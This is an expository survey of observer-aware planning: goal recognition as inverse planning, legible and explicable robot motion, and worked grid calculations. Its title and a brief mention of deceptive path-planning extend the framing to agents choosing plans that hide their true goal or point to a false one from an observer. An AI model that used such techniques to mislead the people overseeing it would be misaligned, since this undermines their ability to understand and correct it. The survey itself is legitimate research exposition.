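# Planning what an observer will believe: legible, explicable, obfuscating and deceptive plans

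## The agent, the observer and how an observer infers a goal

In artificial intelligence, planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that takes an agent from its current state to a goal. The agent can be a robot, a program or a person. Each action has a cost, such as the time or distance it takes, and the agent normally prefers plans with a lower cost. An observer who watches the agent draws conclusions from the plan about what the agent wants and what it will do next. An agent that can foresee those conclusions can choose its plan partly to influence them. It may want the observer to understand it quickly, to find nothing odd in what it does, or to remain unaware of what it wants.

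A woman enters a large hall through a door in the middle of the near wall. The far wall has two more doors, in the left and right corners, and a man at a table wants to know which one she is heading for. She is the agent, and he is the observer, who watches the agent act and infers its goal, its plan or something else about it. The two far doors are the candidate goals, which are the goals the observer considers possible. Each has a prior probability, which is how likely he thinks it is before she moves. He will soon have a good idea of her goal if she cuts across to the left side at once, but he will have to wait if she walks up the middle and turns only at the end. Where rows of tables keep her from walking diagonally, both routes are equally long, so she can choose to help or hinder him without walking any farther.

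A legible plan makes the agent's true goal easy to infer from its early part. An explicable plan stays close to what the observer expects of her, given the goal he ascribes to her, and a predictable plan lets him foresee its remaining steps. An obfuscating plan leaves him unable to tell which of several goals or plans is hers, and a deceptive plan hides the true goal, sometimes by pointing to a false one. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sorted out this vocabulary after finding that the literature used much of it in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses. All these terms depend on an observer model, meaning the agent's assumptions about what the observer sees, expects and considers possible, and how he updates his beliefs. According to the paper, such a model can include his beliefs about the state of the world, the goals, abilities and preferences he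 ascribes to the agent, which actions he can perceive, and how much computing he can do.

### Planning run backwards

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions. For a long time, programs did this by searching a library of plans, written by an engineer, for the one that best matched the agent's actions. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) removed the need for this library. Its observer needs only a description of the world (the available actions, their effects and their costs) and a slightly modified planner, a program that takes a goal and returns a plan. The observer runs the planner on each candidate goal and checks whether the observed actions fit the result. Under the paper's definition, a goal accounts for the observations if at least one lowest-cost plan for that goal contains them.

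That definition is too strict for most real behaviour, since a single wasted step can rule out the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 follow-up, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gives an example on an eleven-by-eleven grid with six candidate goals. The agent reaches its destination by a route that is not part of any optimal plan for any of the six, so the 2009 definition rules them all out. The follow-up therefore replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability for each goal. In the example, three goals are the most probable until the third step, two after the seventh, and only the true one after the eleventh.

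Psychologists had arrived at much the same idea about people. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts from the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents choose actions that achieve their goals efficiently. An observer infers a goal by applying this principle in reverse, much as vision works back from an image to the scene that produced it. The observer expects the agent to prefer efficient plans, but not always to choose them. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strong the observer takes this preference to be. When β is zero, the observer expects random behaviour. As β grows, the observer expects the agent to keep more strictly to the most efficient plan, and so treats any detour as stronger evidence about the agent's goal.

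### From costs to probabilities

A formula for the observer's conclusion follows from two assumptions that Ramírez and Geffner state. The first is that an agent with goal g follows a plan π with a probability proportional to exp(−β c(π)), where c(π) is the cost of the plan. The second is that the probability of some observed behaviour, given g, can be approximated by the probability of the lowest-cost plan that contains it. This is the largest term in the exact sum, which covers every plan that contains the behaviour and may have enormously many terms.

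Write s for the start, n for the agent's current position, O for the route the observer has watched from s to n, and d(x, g) for the cheapest cost of getting from x to g. The cheapest plan for g that begins with O costs c(O) + d(n, g): what the agent has already spent, plus the least it still has to spend. The cheapest plan for g of any kind costs d(s, g). Dividing the weight of one by the weight of the other gives the likelihood of the route:

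P(O | g) ≈ exp(−β [c(O) + d(n, g) − d(s, g)])

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior and then rescales the results so that they add up to one across the goals. The cost already spent, c(O), is the same number whichever goal the agent has. It contributes the same factor, exp(−β c(O)), to every goal, and the rescaling removes it. What remains is the posterior, the observer's probability after watching:

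P(g | n) ∝ P(g) · exp(−β [d(n, g) − d(s, g)])

The bracket is the change in the agent's distance to the goal since the start, so it is negative if the agent has moved closer and positive if it has moved away. Subtracting d(s, g) keeps a goal from looking likely just because it was close to where the agent started. It also makes the bracket zero for every goal at the start, so the posterior there equals the prior.

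The observer's probabilities no longer depend on the route, only on the start, the current position and the map. An agent that reaches n after three detours therefore leaves the observer with the same probabilities as one that goes there directly. A wasted step is evidence that the agent is wasteful, but it is equally surprising under every goal. Anything a detour reveals about the destination is already reflected in the agent's current position.

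In 2017 Masters and Sardina proved a result of this kind for agents moving through a map, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*. The spent cost does not cancel exactly in their slightly different formula, so their theorem covers only the order of the goals. With equal priors, the current location alone ranks the goals in the same order as the whole sequence of observations. One application they give is airport security. If the entrances and gates are known, a security team can work out before anyone arrives where a given gate becomes the most likely destination, and watch those spots instead of following every passenger through the terminal.

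### A grid with two goals

We can represent the hall from the beginning as a small grid, which later sections also use. Positions have the form (column, row). Each step moves the agent one cell left, right, up or down and costs 1, and there are no obstacles. The agent starts at (4,0), in the middle of the bottom row. Its real goal, A, is at (0,8), the upper left corner, and the other candidate goal, B, is at (8,8), the upper right. The observer gives A and B equal priors and has β = 0.25.

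Both goals are 12 steps from the start. Suppose the agent first steps left to (3,0). A is now 11 steps away and B is 13, so the bracket is −1 for A and +1 for B. The weights are exp(0.25) = 1.284 and exp(−0.25) = 0.779, and P(A) = 1.284 / (1.284 + 0.779) = 0.62. After four steps to the left, the agent is at (0,0), 8 steps from A and 16 from B. The brackets are −4 and +4, the weights are 2.718 and 0.368, and P(A) = 0.88.

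| Steps left | Position | Cost to A | Cost to B | P(A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (4,0) | 12 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (3,0) | 11 | 13 | 0.62 |
| 2 | (2,0) | 10 | 14 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (1,0) | 9 | 15 | 0.82 |
| 4 | (0,0) | 8 | 16 | 0.88 |

Each step left multiplies the odds on A by exp(0.5), about 1.65. A step up leaves the odds unchanged because it brings the agent one step closer to both goals. The agent could therefore climb the middle column to (4,8), level with both goals, and the observer would still assign A a probability of 0.50. The probability would also return to 0.50 if the agent walked four cells left and then four cells back.

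The observer's prior and β also affect the result. If the observer initially thought B three times as likely as A, one step left would raise P(A) only to 0.35, and four steps to 0.71. If β were 2, the first step alone would raise P(A) from 0.50 to 0.98. The low value used here, 0.25, describes a cautious observer and keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, where differences between plans would be hard to see. But when β is this low, the number of routes grows with length faster than their weights shrink, so the derivation's sum over all plans diverges. On this grid, the formula is therefore best treated as an assumption about how the observer judges.

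### The original test, and where it differs

For each goal g, Ramírez and Geffner computed the cost of the lowest-cost plan that complies with the observations O and the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does not, instead of comparing the observed behaviour with the lowest-cost plan overall. They subtracted the second cost from the first and converted the difference Δ into a probability with an S-shaped curve, P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), which makes the probabilities of complying and not complying add up to one. The smaller Δ is, the better the goal predicts what the observer saw.

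On the grid, after one step left, Δ is 0 for A, because a route that starts by going up is just as short, and 2 for B. The likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.38, so P(A) is 0.57 instead of 0.62. After four steps left, P(A) is 0.81 instead of 0.88. The original test ranks the goals in the same order but puts their probabilities slightly closer together.

Masters and Sardina found that subtracting the cost of an optimal plan, instead of that of the best plan that avoids the observations, changes the cost comparison only when every optimal plan for the goal contains the observations. An example comes from Ramírez and Geffner. An agent on a grid without diagonal moves walks straight up, and there are three goals above it, one directly ahead, one to the left and one to the right. All three have an optimal route that begins this way, but the goal straight ahead has no other optimal route. Avoiding the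 observed steps would add two moves to the route to the middle goal and none to the routes to the others. The original test, which uses the plan that avoids the observations, gives the middle goal a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each, whereas the simpler subtraction gives each a third.

Ramírez and Geffner consider this a point in favour of their version, because the middle goal does predict the upward steps better. That is a reasonable argument, but the advantage is easily lost. Masters and Sardina built a map with two lowest-cost routes to one goal and 3,003 to another, and put the agent on a route that served both. Judged by the number of routes, the goal with two predicts the observed steps far better. The original test rates the goals as equal, because one alternative of the same cost is enough to bring Δ to zero. Masters and Sardina also report that their implementation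 of the original test broke down in mazes with a single path, where no plan avoids the observations and Δ is minus infinity. This looks like a fault of the implementation, because the curve itself tends to 1 there, which is harmless.

In practice the choice is mostly about speed. On the maps of connected rooms, the original test took four to twelve times as long. The special case never came up in the random scenarios that Masters and Sardina generated on existing benchmark maps, and it doesn't arise for an observer who has seen the agent's first step on the two-goal grid, where 495 shortest routes lead to each goal. When Masters and Sardina put the location-only difference into the S-shaped curve, the top-ranked goal stayed the same, but the probabilities matched the original exactly in only about a quarter to three fifths of the problems. A planner whose objective depends on how sure the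 observer is, and not only on which goal he favours, therefore has to specify which curve the observer uses.

### Watching live, reading the record, seeing only part

The man in the hall watches live and revises his opinion at each step, while someone who watches a recording the next day can use all of the woman's movements at once. If she has gone through the left door, the recording shows where she finished, but the viewer may still ask what she had in mind halfway across. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) gives a different equation for each task. The live observer computes the probability of a goal at time t from the movements up to that time. The observer with the recording multiplies that result by the probability of all later movements, given the goal. If the agent can never change its goal, the ending also reveals what the goal was at every earlier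 moment. Otherwise, the recording may show that the woman was heading for the right door until she changed her mind.

People seem to allow for the possibility that an agent has changed its goal. In the 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes with three lettered goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. The average ratings correlated at 0.97 with a model in which the agent's goal could change, and at 0.82 with a model in which it was fixed. In a retrospective task, 16 participants saw the longer path and were asked which goal the alien had at a marked earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. The best-fitting β was also lower in the retrospective task, so participants took the agent to be noisier. Baker and colleagues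 suggest that this may be because the task was harder, or because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

A crude rule that picked whatever the agent had last moved toward did nearly as well as the best model (0.96 live, 0.91 in retrospect), so the high correlations alone are weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from trials in which an alien had walked around a wall with a gap in it and its latest moves fit goals A and B equally well. The crude rule rates the two goals about the same, but participants thought A nearly twice as likely, apparently because an alien bound for B would have used the gap.

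This bears on the formula's omission of the route taken so far. The formula can still account for the detour around the wall, because the detour leaves the alien in a poor place for reaching B. It does not account for changes of mind, because it describes an observer who takes the goal as fixed, which is a simplification of what people do. On the grid, after four steps left and four back, the formula gives 0.50. An observer who thinks that goals can change would lean to B, having just seen four steps in a row toward B's side.

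Observers also differ in how much they see. Under full observation, the observer sees every step and also sees the agent stop. Seeing the stop matters because the formula gives A a probability of only 0.88 even when the agent is at A, since the agent might still walk on to B. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, therefore assume a final observation in which the agent stays where it is. Under partial observation, some steps are missing. Ramírez and Geffner handle this by requiring only that a plan contain the observed actions in the right order, with any number of unseen actions in between. In one of their tests, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw a tenth of the actions, an average of six words tied for most likely, and the true word was always among them. The average fell to 2.2 words when the observer saw half the actions and to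 1.1 when the observer saw all of them.

Gaps in the record don't affect the posterior formula as long as the observer knows the agent's latest position. A worse problem arises when the observer can't tell one action from another. Chakraborti and colleagues represent this with an observation model, which maps each action and resulting state to the signal the observer receives. Several actions can share a signal. If the man in the hall could see how far up the room the woman had come but not which side she was on, any route that kept moving up the room would leave his posterior at 0.50.

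### Beliefs about beliefs

The man's belief that the woman is heading for door A is first-order because it is about her goal rather than anyone's belief. If she believes that he believes she is heading for A, her belief is second-order, or nested, because it is about his belief. An agent that plans for an observer's inferences needs second-order beliefs. On the grid, the agent knows that its goal is A. If it has wandered to column 6, it must also represent that the observer assigns A a probability of 0.27. This does not conflict with what the agent knows, because it can represent the observer's belief correctly without sharing it.

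The observer doesn't need to think about minds. Baker and colleagues leave the agent's beliefs out of their model, so the surroundings and the goal together determine what the agent will probably do. They took this scheme from Gergely and Csibra's account of how infants understand action, which doesn't refer to mental states. One could even replace the man with a camera and a program that evaluates the posterior formula. The program would have no representation of a person and would only compute a probability for each door. The woman who wants to influence those probabilities still has to estimate them, and her estimate is a belief about what the observer has concluded, so the nesting comes from the planner.

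In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström discuss estimating the observer's perspective through a second-order theory of mind, which links the planner's version of the task to the observer's. (Theory of mind is the ability to ascribe mental states to others.) In the simplest case, the planner assumes that both versions are the same and runs the formula at every position it might pass through, using the priors and the β that it ascribes to the observer. Its second-order belief is then only as accurate as those assumptions. A planner that assumes β = 0.25 will expect the observer's belief to be 0.62 after its first step left, but if his β is really 2, his belief is already 0.98.

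## Legible plans: making the goal easy to infer

A robot and a person are clearing a table. Two objects are left, close together, and the person wants to take whichever one the robot doesn't. The sooner the person knows which object the robot is reaching for, the better they can work together. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call a motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from the part seen so far. They distinguish this from predictability, which means that the motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

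The goal of an efficient reach is often hard to infer. When two objects stand side by side, the shortest path to one is also nearly the shortest path to the other for much of the way. If the arm swings out to the side of its target away from the other object, it travels farther, but an observer can soon tell that the other object is an unlikely goal.

### Scoring a path

Later in 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, showed how a robot can compute such a motion. They score a path by the probability that the observer gives the true goal, averaged over the whole path, with early moments counting most. For a plan of T steps that passes through the positions n₁, n₂, ..., n_T on its way to the true goal g*, the score is

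Legibility = Σ f(t) · P(g* | n_t) / Σ f(t)

where both sums run over the steps t and f(t) is the weight of step t. (For a continuous motion, integrals replace the sums.) One choice of weight that they suggest is f(t) = T − t, which falls steadily to zero at the end. By then the observer can usually tell the goal whatever the path was.

The probability P(g* | n_t) comes from the posterior formula in the previous section, with β absorbed into the units of cost. Ramírez and Geffner derived a similar formula by keeping only the largest term of a sum over all plans. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, start from the full sum over all trajectories and show that, if the cost is quadratic, the sum equals its largest term times a constant. This constant is the same for every goal, so it cancels. The formula is therefore better justified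 for a smoothly moving arm than for the two-goal grid, where the full sum diverges.

### Two routes of equal length

On the grid, the agent starts at (4,0) and wants to reach A at (0,8), but the observer thinks the goal could also be B at (8,8). The agent can go four steps left and then eight up, or eight steps up and then four left. Both routes take 12 steps.

| Steps taken | Weight | Left first: position | P(A) | Up first: position | P(A) |
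| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | (3,0) | 0.62 | (4,1) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | (2,0) | 0.73 | (4,2) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | (1,0) | 0.82 | (4,3) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8 | (0,0) | 0.88 | (4,4) | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | (0,4) | 0.88 | (4,8) | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3 | (0,5) | 0.88 | (3,8) | 0.62 |
| 10 | 2 | (0,6) | 0.88 | (2,8) | 0.73 |
| 11 | 1 | (0,7) | 0.88 | (1,8) | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0 | (0,8) | 0.88 | (0,8) | 0.88 |

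The weights of all twelve steps add up to 66. For the left-first route, the weighted probabilities add up to 53.2, which gives a score of 0.81. For the up-first route, they add up to 34.1, which gives a score of 0.52, barely above the probability the observer gave A at the start. If every step counted equally, the scores would be 0.84 and 0.59. A staircase that alternates left and up until it reaches column 0 scores 0.75 with the falling weights. None of the 495 shortest routes to A beats the left-first one, because it keeps the agent as far left as possible after every step.

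The agent can therefore gain a lot of legibility here without walking any farther, but that isn't always possible. Suppose there were a third goal at (4,8), midway between A and B, and the agent were heading there. A step up would bring it closer to all three goals by the same amount, and a step to either side would favour one of the outer goals, so no route would raise the observer's probability for the true goal above one third. Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar result for an arm with several targets in a row. The most legible path to the middle target was the direct one, because any exaggeration would have pointed to a neighbouring target.

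The score can also reward wasted steps when plans differ in length. The agent could walk to (0,0), pace up and down column 0 for eight steps, and then go on to A. The observer would learn nothing from the pacing, but the score would rise from 0.81 to 0.84 because more of the plan would fall in the stretch where P(A) is 0.88. This can't happen with Dragan and Srinivasa's trajectories, which all take the same time. On the grid, a penalty of 0.01 per step is enough to prevent it, because the first two wasted steps add only 0.010 to the score and the penalty would subtract 0.02.

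### Why exaggeration needs a limit

To find a legible trajectory, Dragan and Srinivasa start from the most efficient one and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the legibility score fastest. With two goals side by side, the path bends away from the wrong goal because this raises the score, even though they never program the robot to exaggerate.

Without a limit, the trajectory can keep bending further. Dragan and Srinivasa's cost adds up the squared speed over the whole motion, so the lowest cost of reaching a goal in a given time grows with the square of the distance. As a result, each centimetre the hand moves away from the wrong goal and toward the side of the right one multiplies the odds on the right goal by the same factor, even when the hand has already swung far past the target. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the trajectory's cost can become arbitrarily high in such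 a scene. This result depends on how the cost is defined. In the two-goal grid, the agent would gain nothing by going left of column 0, even if the grid continued there, since each step would put it one step farther from both goals.

A real observer would not grow more and more certain as the arm swung wider. He might decide that the robot was broken or that it wanted neither object, a possibility that the next section treats as the unknown-model hypothesis. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore restrict the search to trajectories whose cost stays below a limit. They call the permitted region a trust region, because they trust their observer model only inside it. Once the trajectory reaches the limit, each adjustment follows the gradient of

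Legibility(ξ) − λ C(ξ)

where ξ is the trajectory, C(ξ) is its cost, and the algorithm sets λ so that the cost does not exceed the limit. The limit then works as a cost penalty: further exaggeration has to be worth what it costs.

How much the robot needs to exaggerate its motion depends on the scene. In the 2014 article, Dragan and Srinivasa show that the path bends more when the goals are closer together, and also when they are closer to the start, because a short detour toward the wrong goal is only slightly less efficient there and the observer has less reason to rule it out. In one example with an obstacle, the legible path runs closer to the obstacle than the observer would expect, because that side separates the two goals better. Since the method improves a path by small adjustments, it can get stuck on one that is better than similar paths but not the best overall.

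### Testing the score on viewers

The first experiment tested whether people recognise the goal sooner when the score is higher. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and divided them between this question and a separate one about predictability. In the goal-recognition test, each person watched a slowed-down video of a single reach toward one of two nearby objects and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal. The reach was either direct or exaggerated, and the character making it was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human whose head was out of the picture. A wrong guess earned no points, and a correct guess earned more the earlier it came.

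The exaggerated reaches scored 6.75 on average and the direct ones 5.73 (p = 0.019), while random guesses at random times would have scored 2.5. This result supports the calculated score, although the advantage is modest. The calculated scores for HERB's two reaches also differed only slightly, at 0.67 and 0.63.

In a second experiment, reported in *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa looked for the point at which exaggeration stops helping. They computed seven trajectories for a moving dot, from the direct path to one with a cost limit of 320, showed each participant only one, and collected 297 usable responses. All trajectories with a limit of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the direct path, and the average score peaked at a limit of 40.

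They had expected legibility to fall beyond the peak, but it did not fall significantly. This may be because people chose when to stop the video and answer. With the widest detour, almost everyone either guessed at the start or waited until the end, so the measure would not have shown whether the middle of the path had become confusing.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore showed another 90 people the first half of a trajectory and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence. Confidence, counted as negative when the guess was wrong, was higher at a limit of 40 than for either the direct path or the limit of 320. The paper reports the difference between 40 and 320 as significant, with p = 0.45. This is probably a misprint, because the reported t value of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.02. The evidence for a limit thus comes mainly from the smaller study, and the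 best value of 40 applies to one dot in one scene.

### Working beside the robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot, so they had to act on their guesses about its goal rather than just watch a video. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant collected the ingredients that matched the colour. Participants could start only once they had worked out, or guessed, which cup the robot was reaching for.

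Each participant worked with the robot under three "programs", whose sequence varied. One produced legible motion, one produced direct, predictable motion, and one produced what the researchers call functional motion, which only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. Each program covered four orders. The third order was the main test because the cups were far from the robot and close to each other. All the motions took the same time. The researchers deliberately used the least legible of a small set of functional trajectories, so comparing legible with predictable motion is more informative than comparing either with functional motion.

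On the third order, people recognised the right cup 33% sooner with legible than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference. Fifteen people also completed the whole order faster with legible motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In the videos, some participants started early and then looked back at the robot to check their guess, losing part of the time they had gained.

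Twelve participants preferred the legible program overall. Legible motion also tended to score higher than predictable motion on rating scales for things like trust and fluency, but the differences were not significant. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more expected too, perhaps because it had made their job easier. In a follow-up, 16 people who did not have to infer a goal chose the predictable motion as the better match for their expectations about 70% of the time.

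Some participants saw intentions in the functional motion, which had no communicative purpose. One said the robot "tricked me", and another thought it was searching before it chose a cup. A robot that ignores its observer may still seem to be trying to mislead them.

### From arm movements to task plans

A plan for delivering parcels or stacking blocks has no curve to exaggerate, but its early actions can still reveal or hide its goal. The left-first route on the grid is already an example of this. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (2018), MacNally and colleagues asked how an agent should choose its actions so that an observer recognises its goal when the two have no other way to communicate. They called this transparent planning. As Persiani and Hellström describe it, the method uses partially observable Markov decision processes, a framework for planning when some of what matters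 has to be inferred, to model how different ways of choosing actions change the observer's beliefs. Persiani and Hellström consider transparent planning equivalent to legible planning. (Another definition, the j-legible plan, only asks that no more than j candidate goals remain possible.)

Persiani and Hellström's own method does without a specially built planner. It works on any problem written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and has four steps:

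1. A diverse planner, which looks for many different plans for the same goal, finds up to k plans for the true goal.
2. The method translates the problem and the plans into the observer's version of the task, using the agent's second-order model of what the observer knows.
3. A goal recogniser goes through each plan one action at a time. After every action it compares the observer's probabilities with the ideal, in which the true goal has probability 1. The average over all the actions is the plan's legibility.
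4. The method picks the plan with the highest legibility minus γ times its length, where γ is a penalty set by the user.

Their example of the second step is a scout robot in a building full of toxic gas, whose commander follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the commander's map doesn't show. It uses the commander's map to judge how legible a route is and its own map to calculate the route's cost. It chooses a route over difficult ground because that route stays clear of the other rooms that could be its goal.

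For each goal, the recogniser in the third step divides the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions. It gives goals with a higher ratio a higher probability. After four steps left on the two-goal grid, the ratio is 12/12 = 1 for A and 12/20 = 0.6 for B. If the agent then wasted eight steps and came back to the same cell, the ratios would be 0.60 and 0.43, which are closer together, so this observer would become less sure of A. Under the posterior formula, the wasted steps cancel and the probabilities would stay the same.

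Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems from each and four candidate goals per problem. The table shows their results for six of the domains when the observer sees every action and k is 200. A legibility gain of 1 means the chosen plan is no more legible than the optimal plan, and a relative length of 2 means it is twice as long as the optimal plan.

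| Domain | Gain, no penalty | Relative length | Gain, γ = 0.01 | Relative length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How much longer a plan must be to make its goal clear varies by domain, and in some domains extra length barely helps or doesn't help at all. In the campus domain, a plan 10% longer was considerably clearer, while in the grid domain a plan a third longer gained almost nothing. Persiani and Hellström write that they could always increase legibility by accepting longer plans, but in the intrusion domain there was no gain under full observation. A small gain appeared there only when the observer missed some of the actions or their details. In the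 logistics domain, missing information reduced the gain, which fell from 3.08 to 1.15 when 80% of the information was missing.

The very long plans in logistics and blocks come from loops of actions that keep raising the legibility score. Persiani and Hellström don't explain how the loops do this, but the ratio suggests one way. Ten wasted steps lower it to 20/30 = 0.67 for a goal 20 steps away and to 10/20 = 0.50 for a goal 10 steps away, so wasted steps count as evidence for the more distant goal. The penalty γ limits such plans, but it must be set carefully, because at γ = 0.1 the method returned plans that were hardly more legible than the optimal ones.

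The search can also miss the best plan, since it only compares the plans that the diverse planner returns. Without a penalty, the average gain over all domains rose from 1.31 with 50 plans to 1.54 with 200, while the average relative length rose from 1.36 to 2.09. No people took part, and the same recogniser both chose and scored the plans, so the results show only that the search finds plans that score well with that recogniser. Persiani and Hellström leave to future work whether people would find the chosen plans clearer.

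### When the goal belongs to the observer

In all these cases the agent knows the goal and the observer doesn't. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers the reverse. A person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot guesses what the person wants and helps the arm get there. The user knows the goal is the tissue and not the cup beside it, but doesn't know whether the robot has understood. An efficient movement toward the tissue could also be heading for the cup, so a cautious user keeps steering even when the robot could finish alone.

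The robot's belief about the user's goal is first-order, and the user's belief about that belief is second-order. A robot that plans for the user's conclusion is, strictly speaking, one level higher still. Liu and colleagues avoid modelling all these levels. Their robot asks how likely a user would be to make a given movement if the user were heading for the tissue, and how likely if the user were heading for the most easily confused alternative. The legibility of a movement a in state s is the difference between the logarithms:

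L(a) = log π(a | s, g*) − log max π(a | s, g)

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that a user with goal g would make the movement, g* is the goal the robot has inferred, and the maximum is over all the other goals. On the two-goal grid, with g* = A and β = 0.25, a step left from the start would score 0.5 and a step up would score 0. Each score is the logarithm of the factor by which that step multiplies the odds that the goal is A.

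At every moment, the robot chooses the movement with the best sum of λL(a) and closeness to the inferred goal. It only considers directions within a cone around the straight line to that goal, which also limits exaggeration. Because it doesn't plan a complete path in advance, it can react to whatever the user does next. The arm's movement mixes the user's command with the robot's. The user's share falls from 60% toward 20% as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal, and if the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. The robot thus has the most control late in the movement, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa put the most weight on the beginning. This difference is hard to avoid when the robot must first infer the goal.

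In a simulation with 20 participants, two targets lay in almost the same direction from the start. The program paused each trial halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance (λ = 0), they felt understood in 38% of trials and named the inferred target correctly in 54%, close to chance. With λ = 5, both figures were 96%, and with λ = 10, both were 99%. The second question is a limited test because a participant who simply assumed that the robot had understood would answer correctly whenever it had, and the published results don't separately report the trials in which it had not.

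Making the robot's motion more legible by raising λ from 5 to 10 increased the average intuitiveness rating from 6.70 to 8.35 out of 10, but the collaboration rating stayed at about 7, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible assistance, their joystick input fell by 27% and their rating of the collaboration rose from 5.28 to 8.17, but the average reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra 1.2 seconds is probably worthwhile for someone who finds the joystick tiring.

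Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A legible movement toward the cup should show the user the mistake sooner, which is one reason to use it. But the robot also takes more control as its confidence grows, so the user would have to push harder to correct it.

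## Explicable and predictable plans: matching what the observer expects

A legible plan helps an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal. But an observer who knows the goal, perhaps because he set the task, may still find the plan strange. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest plan, but people who don't know about this limitation will be baffled.

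An explicable plan stays close to what the observer expects. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the goal the observer ascribes to the agent need not be its real one. An agent pursuing a different goal can still be explicable, as long as it also achieves the expected goal in the expected way.

### Two models of one agent

The agent plans with its own model of the task, which covers the actions it can take, their costs and the initial state. The observer has his own model of the task, and a plan that is best in one model can look wasteful in the other. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines a plan as explicable if its cost in the observer's model is close to the lowest cost in that model.

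Suppose the observer of the two-goal grid knows that the agent is going from (4,0) to A at (0,8) and has a correct model of the grid. He expects a route of 12 steps, and all 495 such routes are equally explicable.

Suppose that water has spilled across row 4, in every cell left of column 5. The agent knows about the water, but the observer doesn't. Stepping into a wet cell costs the agent 4 instead of 1, so a route that crosses the water once costs 11 + 4 = 15. Going around through column 5 takes 14 dry steps and costs 14. The detour is therefore the agent's best plan, but in the observer's model it costs 2 more than the best plan.

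Zhang and colleagues have the agent choose the plan π with the lowest value of

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H)

where cost(π) is the plan's cost to the agent, π_H is the plan the observer expects, and dist measures how different the two plans are. The weight α determines how much the agent will pay to meet the observer's expectations. If the distance is the extra cost in the observer's model, the detour scores 14 + 2α and the wet route scores 15. The agent walks through the water if α is greater than 0.5.

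*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) uses a stricter rule, under which the agent chooses the lowest-cost plan among those with the smallest distance. That agent would walk through the water however high the cost. The weighted sum seems the better rule when the observer's expectations are badly wrong, because it lets the agent depart from them when the cost of meeting them is too high.

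### Learning expectations from people

The agent rarely has direct access to the observer's model, so Zhang and colleagues use examples to learn what people find explicable. They assume that people make sense of a plan by assigning its actions to larger tasks. In their illustration, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two places. When it drives to the nearest box, an observer might label the action "collect". If it loads the box and drives away from the storage area, the observer can still label the drive "observe". But if it then turns back without having observed anything, the observer has no label for that move. A plan's explicability is the fraction of its actions that have a label.

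To predict these labels for new plans, Zhang and colleagues train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence by taking its neighbours into account. The planner then uses both the predicted score and the plan's cost to guide its search. They first tested this on simulated rovers, using a fixed rule instead of people to supply the labels. Their planner found more explicable plans than a standard planner did. Where the paper reports plan lengths, these plans were up to 12% longer on average.

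They then tested the method with a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but looked the same as the light ones. To avoid lifting a heavy block, the robot would sometimes make more moves than seemed necessary. Thirteen people watched videos of eight tasks, each with a cost-optimal plan and a plan from the new method, and labelled the actions. They found 97.3% of the actions explicable with the new method and 77.8% with the optimal plans. On average, they rated the new method's plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the optimal plans 6.92 (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

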